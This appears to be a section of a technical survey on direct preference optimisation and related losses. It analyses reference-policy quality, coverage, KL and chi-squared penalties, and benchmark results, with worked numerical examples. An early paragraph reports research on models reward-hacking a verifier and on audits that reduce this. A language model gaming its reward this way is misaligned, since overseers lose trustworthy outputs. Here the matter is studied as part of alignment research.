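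Kalai and colleagues' method, consensus sampling, needs only samples and probabilities, which language models provide. However, it requires several safe models that often give similar probabilities to the same answers, and the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the text. They apply the method to models that are already trained and do not train a policy against the result, so their work does not show how it would serve as a reference under optimisation. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends consensus sampling by identifying models that are unsafe for a particular task and excluding them from the group decision.

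Other follow-up work uses a human helper without the Bayesian imitator. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives an algorithm that mostly follows an ordinary learning method but consults a mentor in unfamiliar situations. Its average shortfall in reward and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help both tend to zero, under assumptions that include some ability to generalise between similar situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) lets the agent abstain when consulting a mentor is impractical. Its algorithm learns only from inputs familiar enough that a mistake cannot be catastrophic. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and no algorithm can make its average shortfall tend to zero.

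Moya and colleagues focus on the reward. They prove that no method using only the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, because the same training record is compatible with opposite views about which accepted answers are right. This also applies to a KL penalty if its reference carries no information about correctness. They therefore add audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct, and adjust each update to make the hacks they find less likely. In the digit task, this raised correctness from 2.2 to 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them.

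## Direct preference optimisation and the quality of its reference

A team that trains on a learned reward can inspect the reward and the reference separately. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the two. It trains the policy on preference pairs in one supervised stage, without a reward model or samples from the policy, and infers how much people like an answer from how much more or less likely the policy makes it than the reference does. The reference therefore affects what the policy learns from every comparison.

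### From the closed form to a loss

The regularised optimum for one prompt is π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The sum Z is intractable, but it is the same for every answer to the prompt. Subtracting the reward of a rejected answer y_l from that of a preferred answer y_w removes it:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β [log(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))].

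In the three-answer example at β = 1, the log-ratios of C and A are 1.32 and −0.68. They differ by 2, which is the gap between the two rewards.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y_w is σ of the reward difference. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy π in place of π* and fit it by maximum likelihood, so the loss for one pair is

−log σ(β [log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]).

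They prove that this form can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so the substitution loses nothing in principle.

Let the policy's margin m be its log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and let the reference margin m_ref be the same quantity for the reference. The loss is then −log σ(β(m − m_ref)). Each training step raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight proportional to σ(−β(m − m_ref)). Training usually starts from the reference, so this sigmoid starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as m rises above m_ref. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weight.

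"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned more reward than PPO for a given divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO could use the classifier directly.

### Fitting a reference to the preferred answers

When Rafailov and colleagues don't have the model that wrote the answers, they fit a substitute reference to the preferred ones. They did this for Anthropic's set of 170,000 dialogues, using Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used pairs written by a different model trained similarly to their reference.

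Even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, a reference fitted to the preferred answers would differ from the source model, because it would already lean towards what people like. Suppose the source model gives answer y probability μ(y) and samples the two answers in each pair independently. The preferred answers then have the distribution 2μ(y)w(y), where w(y) is the probability that y is preferred to a random answer from the source.

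| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model fitted to preferred answers | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Optimum at β = 1, source as reference | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Optimum at β = 1, fitted model as reference | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The preferences count twice, once in the reference and once in the loss. If the labels are sound, the result resembles training with a somewhat smaller β. Any labeller bias, such as the fondness for copied sentences that Ziegler and colleagues suspected in their summarisation task, also counts twice.

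### The reference-margin condition

Rearranging the reward formula gives the margin of the regularised optimum:

m* = m_ref + Δr/β,

where Δr is the true reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The optimum makes the preferred answer more probable only if m_ref is greater than −Δr/β. Suppose m_ref is −3, Δr is 0.2 and β is 0.1. The reference gives the rejected answer 20 times the probability of the preferred one. The reward adds 2 to the margin, which leaves it at −1, so the optimum still makes the rejected answer 2.7 times as probable. The ranking would come out right only with β below 0.067.

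Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat this condition as a hidden assumption of DPO. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model and then trains the policy to maximise that reward with a KL penalty.) They argue that DPO and RLHF have the same objective if and only if the condition holds for every pair in the data. Where it fails, they say, RLHF correctly balances reward against divergence, while DPO only optimises for an advantage over the reference and can produce policies that make the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one.

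The condition correctly identifies the pairs that the regularised optimum ranks against people's preferences. The claim that the two methods then have different objectives does not follow if the labels obey the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, people sometimes choose the answer with the lower reward. With a reward difference of 0.2, they choose the better answer 55 percent of the time, so a large dataset contains the pair in both orders. Let p be the probability that the better answer wins, and let z = β(m − m_ref). The expected loss is

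−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z).

The derivative of the expected loss is σ(z) − p, which is zero only when z = Δr, or equivalently when m = m_ref + Δr/β. This margin is m*, whether m* is positive or negative. In the example, the expected loss is 0.6882 at the optimum's margin of −1 and 0.6894 at a margin of zero, so correcting the ranking would increase the loss.

Yang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the two halves of their proof use different labels. They use Bradley–Terry probabilities to show that the methods agree when the condition holds. To show that the methods disagree when the condition fails, they raise the optimum's margin slightly and observe that the loss falls, but they count only the label in which the better answer wins. With that label alone, moving the margin from −1 to zero reduces the loss from 0.598 to 0.554. The same step would also reduce the loss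 for a reference that satisfied the condition, so this argument would rule out equivalence for every reference. In an appendix, they accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of m*.

Yang and colleagues also define an "undesirable solution space" of policies whose margin is negative but higher than the reference's. When m* is negative, the regularised optimum is in this space, because a positive reward difference always puts m* above m_ref. Finding a DPO-trained policy there is therefore no evidence that DPO has departed from RLHF. They acknowledge that RLHF also prefers the rejected answer in these cases. They regard this as a transparent trade-off that a team can diagnose and correct by changing β, but a team using DPO can change β too.

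Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, with Bradley–Terry labels, minimising the expected DPO loss finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the policy class can express. If the class can express the true reward, DPO returns the RLHF policy. This general result places no condition on the reference margin.

### Where training departs from the optimum

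Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so they can't represent every policy. Gopalan and colleagues use an example with three answers, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, to show what can go wrong. The reference is uniform, and the policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The policy can therefore favour the first answer only at the expense of the second, which is the best.

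Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. People usually prefer the first, so DPO raises θ. At β = 10, θ settles near 0.1, which lowers the best answer's probability from 33.3 to 30.1 percent and the average reward from 2 to 1.97. Optimising the penalised reward directly would move θ the other way, to about −0.05. The reference is uniform, so its margin is zero on every pair and it satisfies the condition of Yang and colleagues, but the two methods still disagree. The disagreement comes from the combination of a limited policy and an uneven choice of pairs. Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to the loss to reduce the error, and in their experiments the modified method matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

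Labels are another source of departure, because many datasets contain only one for each pair. On its own, a single label gives a loss that keeps falling as the margin grows, even past m*. The network tends to treat similar pairs alike, so opposite labels on similar pairs can make up for the missing ones, and training normally stops long before the margin becomes extreme. But where the labels are effectively deterministic, DPO's target is further from the reference than any finite reward difference would justify. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes identity preference optimisation (IPO) as addressing this overfitting with a squared loss, which penalises the scaled difference of log-ratios for being above or below a fixed target.

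When the reference policy ranks a pair wrongly, its margin m_ref is negative. As the trained policy's margin rises from m_ref towards zero, the weight on the pair falls, although the ranking is still wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that this keeps the margin below zero. The size of the effect depends on β times the reference margin. In the example with m_ref = −3 and β = 0.1, the weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.43 by the time the margin reaches zero, which would hardly hinder training. With a reference margin of −47, it would fall to 0.009, and an ordinary training run might well end before the ranking changed.

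### How often references disagree with the labels

Large negative margins are common. Yang and colleagues measured the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a public preference dataset and found that 45.5 percent of pairs violated their condition at β = 0.1. The margins had a standard deviation of 46.69, while Δr/β averaged only 0.20.

That average looks too small. It implies a mean reward difference of 0.02, at which people would agree with the labels only 50.5 percent of the time. The reward scores were probably never scaled to fit people's choices. Rescaling them would lower the violation rate, though perhaps by less than one might expect. If the margins were normally distributed with the reported spread, the violation rate of 45.5 percent would imply a mean margin near 5. Raising the average reward difference to 1, which corresponds to 73 percent agreement, would then lower the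 rate to about 37 percent.

Answer length has a larger influence on the margins. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers nearly always have lower totals. Suppose a preferred answer has 300 tokens that average a log-probability of −0.9, and a rejected one has 200 that average −1.0. The preferred answer is more probable per token, but the reference margin is −270 + 200 = −70. Some of the violations may therefore be due mostly to length and have little to do with how well the reference separates good answers from bad ones.

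A wrong ranking also matters less for a language model than for a policy with three answers. Each of the two answers in this example has a probability below e^(−199), so the model will almost certainly never write either one. Its output depends on how training on these pairs changes its probabilities for other, similar answers.

### Worsened references and benchmark scores

To vary the quality of the reference directly, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the dataset. They then used each degraded model as both the starting point and the reference for training on the remaining pairs. They compared DPO with their own constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds γ times the average margin to the RLHF objective and so rewards correct rankings directly. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, which has about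 800 instructions and uses a strong language model to judge how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Share of data used to damage the reference | Pairs with a negative margin | Pairs that violate the condition | DPO score | CPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
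| 40% | 60.1% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The two middle columns are almost equal because the rewards, on this scale, correct hardly any pairs. DPO did much worse than CPO from the same damaged starting points, so the reference clearly matters to DPO. The trend across rows is harder to interpret, since the more heavily damaged models also had less data left to train on, and DPO scored slightly better at 40 percent than at 30. The experiment also does not test equivalence with RLHF, which would require training an RLHF policy against the same damaged references.

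The gains were smaller when the reference was undamaged. The next table adds Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, and SimPO and ORPO, two losses that don't use a reference.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | 90% interval on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.5% | 19.2% | 17.8 to 20.7 |
| ORPO | 17.3% | 21.7% | 20.6 to 23.0 |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% | 27.2 to 30.4 |
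| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% | 27.3 to 32.3 |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% | 30.7 to 35.0 |

On Arena-Hard, CPO's interval lies just above DPO's and overlaps SimPO's. Yang and colleagues give no intervals for AlpacaEval 2, but with 800 prompts the standard error of one score is about 1.5 points, as large as CPO's lead over DPO.

It is also unclear whether CPO's scores come from the mechanism in its theory. Its loss subtracts an extra term, γ(1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)), from β(m − m_ref). If the reference gives an answer probability e^(−200) and γ is 0.25, the value in the main experiments, this term exceeds 10^86. With whole-answer probabilities like this, the term would hold the gradient weight at 1 for every pair and remove the reference's influence. The proof that the loss approximates the constrained objective requires γ to be smaller than β times the smallest reference probability of any answer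 in the data, and 0.25 cannot meet that condition for whole answers.

### The strength and choice of reference

In an earlier study, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) separated the effect of β from the effect of the reference model. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, based on Mistral and Tulu 2, on about 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, with each model serving as its own reference. They recorded the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score and the ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

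| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tulu: score | Tulu: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate | 68.0% |

Both references ranked most pairs wrongly, and so did the trained policies at β = 0.1, the usual setting at the time. Yet at that β, the log-ratio to the reference, which DPO optimises, ranked 72 percent of pairs correctly for Mistral and 77 percent for Tulu. The formula for m* predicts this pattern when reference margins are large and negative, with the policy improving on the reference for most pairs without reversing its ranking.

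The table also shows that a model can rank more answers correctly without writing better ones. Ranking accuracy kept rising as β fell, but the scores peaked and then dropped, and Tulu broke down at the β that gave it its best accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that with a weak penalty, the probabilities of a small set of tokens changed enormously, some by a factor of about 22,000 on average. The token that ends an answer lost the most probability, so outputs grew longer. A penalty on whole answers does little to prevent such changes at single tokens.

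They then kept the starting models and replaced the reference with a stronger one, either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on its own, or Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40.

| Model being trained | Itself as reference | Mistral-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each figure is the best result over several values of β. Using the much stronger Llama model as the reference helped Tulu slightly, but Mistral did worse with it than with its own reference. Mistral-Instruct helped Mistral, its close relative, but left Tulu worse than before training. Because Tulu 2 derives from Llama 2, Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference must be similar to the model being trained, but they had no reliable way to measure similarity and called for further work.

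With a suitable stronger reference, the best β was 1, far above the 0.01 or 0.02 that worked best when each model was its own reference. This suggests that part of the gain came from imitating the new reference. At β = 10, the gradient weight is below 1 percent once the policy's margin exceeds the reference's by half a nat, so training mostly raises the policy's margins to the reference's. The Mistral model still scored 18.74 at that setting, and its best score was close to the reference's but did not exceed it.

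### Treating negative margins as zero

Many margins remain negative even with a better reference. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, measured margins for three references based on Llama-3-8B. Even the strongest, which had already had preference training with SimPO, ranked about 45 percent of pairs wrongly. They call the loss of gradient on such pairs premature satisfaction. Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, replaces m − m_ref in the loss with m − max(0, m_ref), which sets the reference margin to zero when it is negative and otherwise leaves the loss unchanged.

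With β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12 and Hybrid-DPO gives it 0.73. At β = 0.1, one of the two values Yuan and colleagues tried for losses of this kind, the weights are 0.45 and 0.52. As with the weak gradients above, the change matters mainly for pairs with large negative margins.

Even with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, Hybrid-DPO has a different optimum from DPO. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers and the reference favours one of them by a margin of 3. DPO leaves the margin at 3, because an even split does not shift it. Hybrid-DPO uses a reference margin of 3 for labels that agree with the reference and zero for those that disagree, which gives an optimal margin of 1.5. In the earlier example, where the regularised optimum had a margin of −1, Hybrid-DPO's margin is about +0.66, so it ranks the pair correctly.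 It corrects rankings by giving less weight to the reference wherever labels contradict it.

Whether that is an improvement depends on why the team wanted a reference. If the reference is only the model they hope to improve, its disagreements with the labels are mostly mistakes, but if it stands in for a cautious person, a disagreement may be the protection the team wanted. In the first section's medical example, the reward was higher for a confident answer that the trusted person avoided, and a method that disregards the reference whenever it contradicts a label would discard that caution. Yuan and colleagues note that when the reference is right and the label is wrong, their method may amplify the error more than DPO does.

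With the same data and settings on Llama-3-8B, clipping the margin raised the share of evaluation pairs ranked correctly from 55.9 to 60.4 percent, and a judge preferred Hybrid-DPO's answers to DPO's 55.9 percent of the time. The headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2 percent over DPO on benchmarks, also reflects two other changes. Yuan and colleagues used a reference already trained with SimPO instead of the usual one, and they required an additional margin of 10 for each pair. Averaged over the AlpacaEval 2 scores of two Llama models, the full method beat DPO by 8.9 points. Without these two changes it beat DPO by 4.7 points, so clipping accounts for roughly half of the gain.

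Yang and colleagues tested the same kind of clipping as a baseline for CPO. It had a length-controlled score of 23.9 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for CPO. That comparison leaves out ordinary DPO, so it doesn't contradict the finding that clipping helps. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the reference margin and adds a penalty on the reference's most likely answer. The penalty applies only while the policy ranks the pair wrongly.

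### Losses without a reference

The simplest way to avoid a bad reference is to delete it from the loss, which leaves −log σ(βm). Liu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its answers are. This is the same as using a reference that gives every possible answer equal probability. Such a reference has a margin of zero on every pair, so it never ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one, but it also gives nonsense the same probability as sensible text. With GPT-2's vocabulary, each additional token multiplies the number of possible answers by about 50,000, so the reward would have to fall by about 10.8β per extra token to stop long strings from dominating the optimum.

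In practice, the policy starts from a competent model and trains briefly, so it doesn't get near that optimum. The effect on length still appeared when Liu and colleagues trained Mistral with this loss. The resulting model's answers were about twice as long as the DPO model's. It ranked more pairs correctly (70 percent against 61) but scored lower (12.84 against 16.25).

Successful losses without a reference add some other restraint. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) divides each log-probability by the answer's length. In the notation of Raheja and Pochhi, its loss is

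−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a positive target margin. The 300-token answer in the earlier example, with a margin of −70 in total log-probability, is ahead by 0.1 per token and counts as correctly ranked before the scaling and the target come in. SimPO assumes that average log-probability per token is a fair measure of how much people like an answer, and it applies the same target to a slight preference as to a strong one. Yang and colleagues point out that it does not derive from a KL-penalised objective. Its closeness to the starting model therefore depends on the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps.

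Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers with a term that raises their odds relative to those of the rejected answers. The supervised term partly serves as a reference by keeping the policy near the preferred answers, to which Rafailov and colleagues also fitted their substitute reference. ORPO therefore relies on these answers being good enough to imitate, even though people judged each one only to be better than one alternative.

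The evidence on whether these losses beat DPO is mixed, and the results depend on tuning. ORPO had appeared better than an earlier DPO model trained with β = 0.1 from the same kind of base model. When Liu and colleagues lowered β to 0.01, DPO scored 16.25 and ORPO 14.7. Yuan and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO by 3 to 6 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their main settings. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, SimPO led by 1.7 points on that measure but trailed DPO on Arena-Hard.

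Differences between laboratories are larger than any of these. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and obtained a length-controlled score of 25.1 percent, while Yuan and colleagues obtained 40.9 percent with the same starting model and benchmark. Both used versions of the UltraFeedback dataset, so details of the data and training shifted DPO's score by nearly 16 points, several times the gap between DPO and SimPO in either paper.

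## Preference data from an unknown source: coverage and importance weights

Teams often train on preference pairs whose answers came from somebody else's model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give two widely used datasets as examples in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. The answers in Anthropic's dialogues may come from a different model than the one being fine-tuned, and several models wrote the summaries in the Reddit data. The policy that generated the data, written μ below, is then unknown, and the team has only samples from it.

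DPO's loss contains the reference but not the source distribution μ. As explained earlier, a flexible enough network trained on unlimited Bradley–Terry labels for every pair of answers would reach the regularised optimum, whatever the source. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) make the same point for a wide family of losses in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. With limited data, however, the source determines which answers' rewards can be learned from the labels.

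### Coverage

The coverage coefficient of a policy π, also called its concentrability, is

C(π) = E_π[π(y)/μ(y)] = Σ π(y)²/μ(y).

The average of π(y)/μ(y) over answers y drawn from π equals 1 when π and μ agree and grows as π favours answers that μ rarely gives. Some papers use the largest value of this ratio instead of the average.

The amount of data a learner needs under a single-policy guarantee grows with the coefficient of one good policy that it should match, while under an all-policy guarantee it grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the learner might return. The single-policy guarantee is far more useful because few datasets cover every policy well.

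The next table uses the three-answer example again, with the original reference and β = 1. The two columns have the same regularised optimum and differ only in the model that generated the data.

| | Reference wrote the answers | Another model wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Source's probabilities for A, B and C | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 |
| Coefficient of the regularised optimum | 1.9 | 14.4 |
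| Coefficient of always giving A | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Coefficient of always giving C | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that 100 pairs contain no C | Below one in a billion | 13% |

Data sampled from the reference policy always covers the regularised optimum to some degree. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the closed form implies that π*(y)/π_ref(y) stays below exp(R/β), which is 7.4 here. When another model generates the data, the ratio of π*(y) to that model's probability of y has no such limit. In the second column, response C is 37 times as likely under the optimum as under the source.

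A reference can cover the optimum well without ranking pairs correctly, as the one in the example does despite ranking all three pairs the wrong way round. Conversely, a reference can rank every pair in a dataset correctly even when the dataset doesn't contain the best answer. Agarwal and colleagues add that correct ranking does not guarantee a good policy. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 ranks every pair correctly but gives the worst answer nearly a third of the time.

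### Why a KL penalty can miss errors on rare answers

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a policy exploits errors in a fitted reward. It assumes that the answers in the data come from the reference policy, so μ is π_ref. Suppose the fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of ε over these answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error over the learned policy's answers is at most √C(π) · ε. If C(π) is 100, the average error can be as large as 10ε.

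The KL divergence does not track this risk. The policy in the first section that gives a one-in-a-million answer half the time has a KL divergence of only 6 nats, but its coefficient is about 250,000, which allows an error 500 times the typical one.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the failure with four answers and n comparisons. The reference gives a safe answer half the time and each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n). Otherwise it gives a poor answer. The safe answer has a reward of 0.5 and the poor one 0. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. With n = 1,000, there is a 14 percent chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. Both ways of assigning rewards to the rare answers then fit the data equally well, and the fitted reward may favour the wrong one. The table shows the resulting policies at β = 0.05.

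| | Safe answer | Wrongly favoured answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| Optimum with a KL penalty | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| Optimum with KL and χ² penalties | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

A larger β would fix the KL policy in this case. At β = 0.145, it gives the safe answer 94 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore use a more elaborate construction to show that KL regularisation can fail at every β, because a weak penalty lets the policy exploit the error and a strong one keeps it too close to a mediocre reference.

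### Adding a χ² divergence

The χ² divergence is

D_χ²(π || π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]².

When the reference policy generated the data, C(π) = 1 + 2D_χ²(π || π_ref), so penalising the χ² divergence penalises the quantity that controls the reward error. Researchers call this approach pessimism, meaning that the learner penalises policies whose value is uncertain given the data.

Huang and colleagues turn the idea into χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), which changes one function in DPO. If z is π(y)/π_ref(y), DPO scores an answer by β log z, while χPO scores it by β(z + log z). The loss for a pair is

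−log σ(clip[β(z_w + log z_w) − β(z_l + log z_l)]),

where clipping keeps the difference within twice the largest possible reward. The z comes from the χ² divergence and the logarithm from the KL divergence. Using the χ² divergence alone would let the optimum set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the algebra that recovers rewards from a policy. Any positive weight on the logarithm prevents this.

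With a KL penalty, an answer's probability relative to the reference grows exponentially with its reward. The extra term makes this growth roughly linear for favoured answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the largest possible ratio falls from about 500 million to around 20. The clipping also stops a pair from affecting the policy once the preferred answer is 37 times as probable as under the reference, if the rejected answer's probability has not changed. A 200-token answer reaches that point when each token becomes about 2 percent more probable.

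The guarantee compares the trained policy with any policy π̃ on plain reward. With high probability, the shortfall is at most a constant times

B e^(2R) √(C(π̃)L/n) + β C(π̃) + B² e^(4R) L/(βn),

where n is the number of pairs, L is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies divided by the allowed failure probability, and B limits the reward differences that a candidate policy can imply. The middle term is the cost of too strong a penalty, and the last is the cost of too weak a one. Only the coefficient of π̃ appears, so this is a single-policy guarantee.

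The guarantee requires that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the candidate policies include the optimum under the mixed penalty. The best β depends on C(π̃), which the team doesn't know. If the team chooses β without accounting for C(π̃), the error grows with C(π̃) instead of its square root. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model and is about 22,000 if rewards reach 5. For general preferences, which need not follow any reward, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee.

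χPO also requires the reference policy to have generated the data. If the other model in the coverage table generated them, χPO would assign a coefficient of 10 to a policy that always gives C, when the correct value is 100. The reward error could then be about three times as large as the penalty allows for.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the margins are standard errors over three runs.

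| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The best scores were nearly equal, so χPO's advantage was that it did better at poor settings. Part of that advantage is expected, because at the same β χPO penalises departures from the reference more heavily and stayed much closer to it.

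### When KL regularisation is enough

A learner can also be pessimistic about the reward itself and keep the ordinary KL penalty. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) analyse such a method in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. The learner observes noisy rewards for answers drawn from the reference. It averages the rewards for each answer, subtracts an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the answer appears, and puts the result into the closed form.

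Let K be the number of prompt–answer pairs and C* the largest ratio of π* to the reference. Up to logarithmic factors, the shortfall from the regularised optimum is of order KC*/(βn) when β is above about √(KC*/n), and of order √(KC*/n) when β is smaller. Ji and colleagues prove matching lower bounds, so no method can do much better in the worst case. If KC* is 1,000 and n is 100,000, the rates give about 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.1 when the penalty is very weak.

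This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the protection comes from the deduction from the reward, and Ji and colleagues measure success by the penalised objective instead of plain reward. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that the faster rate is possible without the deduction if the function defining the divergence is strongly convex, which holds for χ² but not for the reverse KL. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) shows that single-policy coverage is also enough with the forward KL.

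*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) shows how a learner can fail without the deduction even when coverage is good. The reference takes a main action half the time, and this action succeeds in three-quarters of cases. It spreads the other half of its probability over many rare actions, each of which succeeds half the time. When there are enough rare actions that each appears about once in the data, many succeed on their only trial and look perfect. With a small β, a learner that uses the raw averages puts at least half its probability on these actions. It loses at least 9 percent of the highest possible reward however large the dataset is, as long as the number of rare actions grows with it. The pessimistic learner's loss tends to zero as the dataset grows.

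Strong regularisation reduces the need for pessimism. Ji and colleagues cite a guarantee for learning from preferences without pessimism, but it is weaker by a factor of e^(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. That factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### What the common losses assume

Agarwal and colleagues treat DPO, IPO and similar methods as minimising a loss on a fixed dataset, and they use separate symbols for the source of the data and the policy inside the log-ratio. Under five assumptions, they bound KL(π* || π), the divergence from the best policy the loss could find to the trained one.

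- The log-probabilities and the loss are bounded.
- One candidate policy minimises the expected loss on every pair at once.
- The loss is proper, meaning that its minimiser for a pair depends only on how often people prefer each answer.
- The source covers π*, so that a small reward error on the data implies a small error on π*'s answers.
- The loss curves upwards around its minimum, so that a nearly minimal loss implies nearly correct log-ratios.

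The coverage assumption can hold even when the ratio π*(y)/μ(y) is very large for individual answers. If reward depends on a small number of features, such as accuracy and tone, the data only have to vary enough in those features. This matters for language models, which almost never write the same long answer twice. But the bound averages over π*'s answers, so, like the guarantee for behaviour cloning, it is less informative about bad answers that only the trained policy gives.

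The curvature assumption separates DPO from IPO because DPO's logistic loss flattens exponentially as the margin grows, while IPO's squared loss has constant curvature. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Reddit summaries with each loss. When the loss included the reference, the difference in log-ratios at the end of training averaged 73 for the logistic loss and 4.7 for the squared loss. The curvatures at those points were 0.00066 and 2, respectively.

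With the logistic loss, summaries improved until about step 2,000 and then collapsed, as the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fell steeply. With the squared loss, quality stayed stable, and including the reference was consistently better than leaving it out. But the squared loss fits a model in which the chance of preferring an answer rises linearly with the reward difference, which is less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

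### Weighting the preference pairs

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers while the policy changes. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this weakens DPO's implicit penalty. Near the reference, the second-order part of the loss has the same gradient as the reverse KL if the pairs come from the current policy. If the pairs come from the reference, the two gradients stop matching as the policy moves away, and training can raise the probability of answers that nobody has compared.

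Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

w = [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] × [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

If the reference wrote both answers, the weighted average equals the average over fresh pairs from the current policy. Products of whole-answer ratios vary greatly, so Nguyen and colleagues cap the weight. Among the caps they tried, a cap of about 2.7 gave the highest win rate on Reddit summaries.

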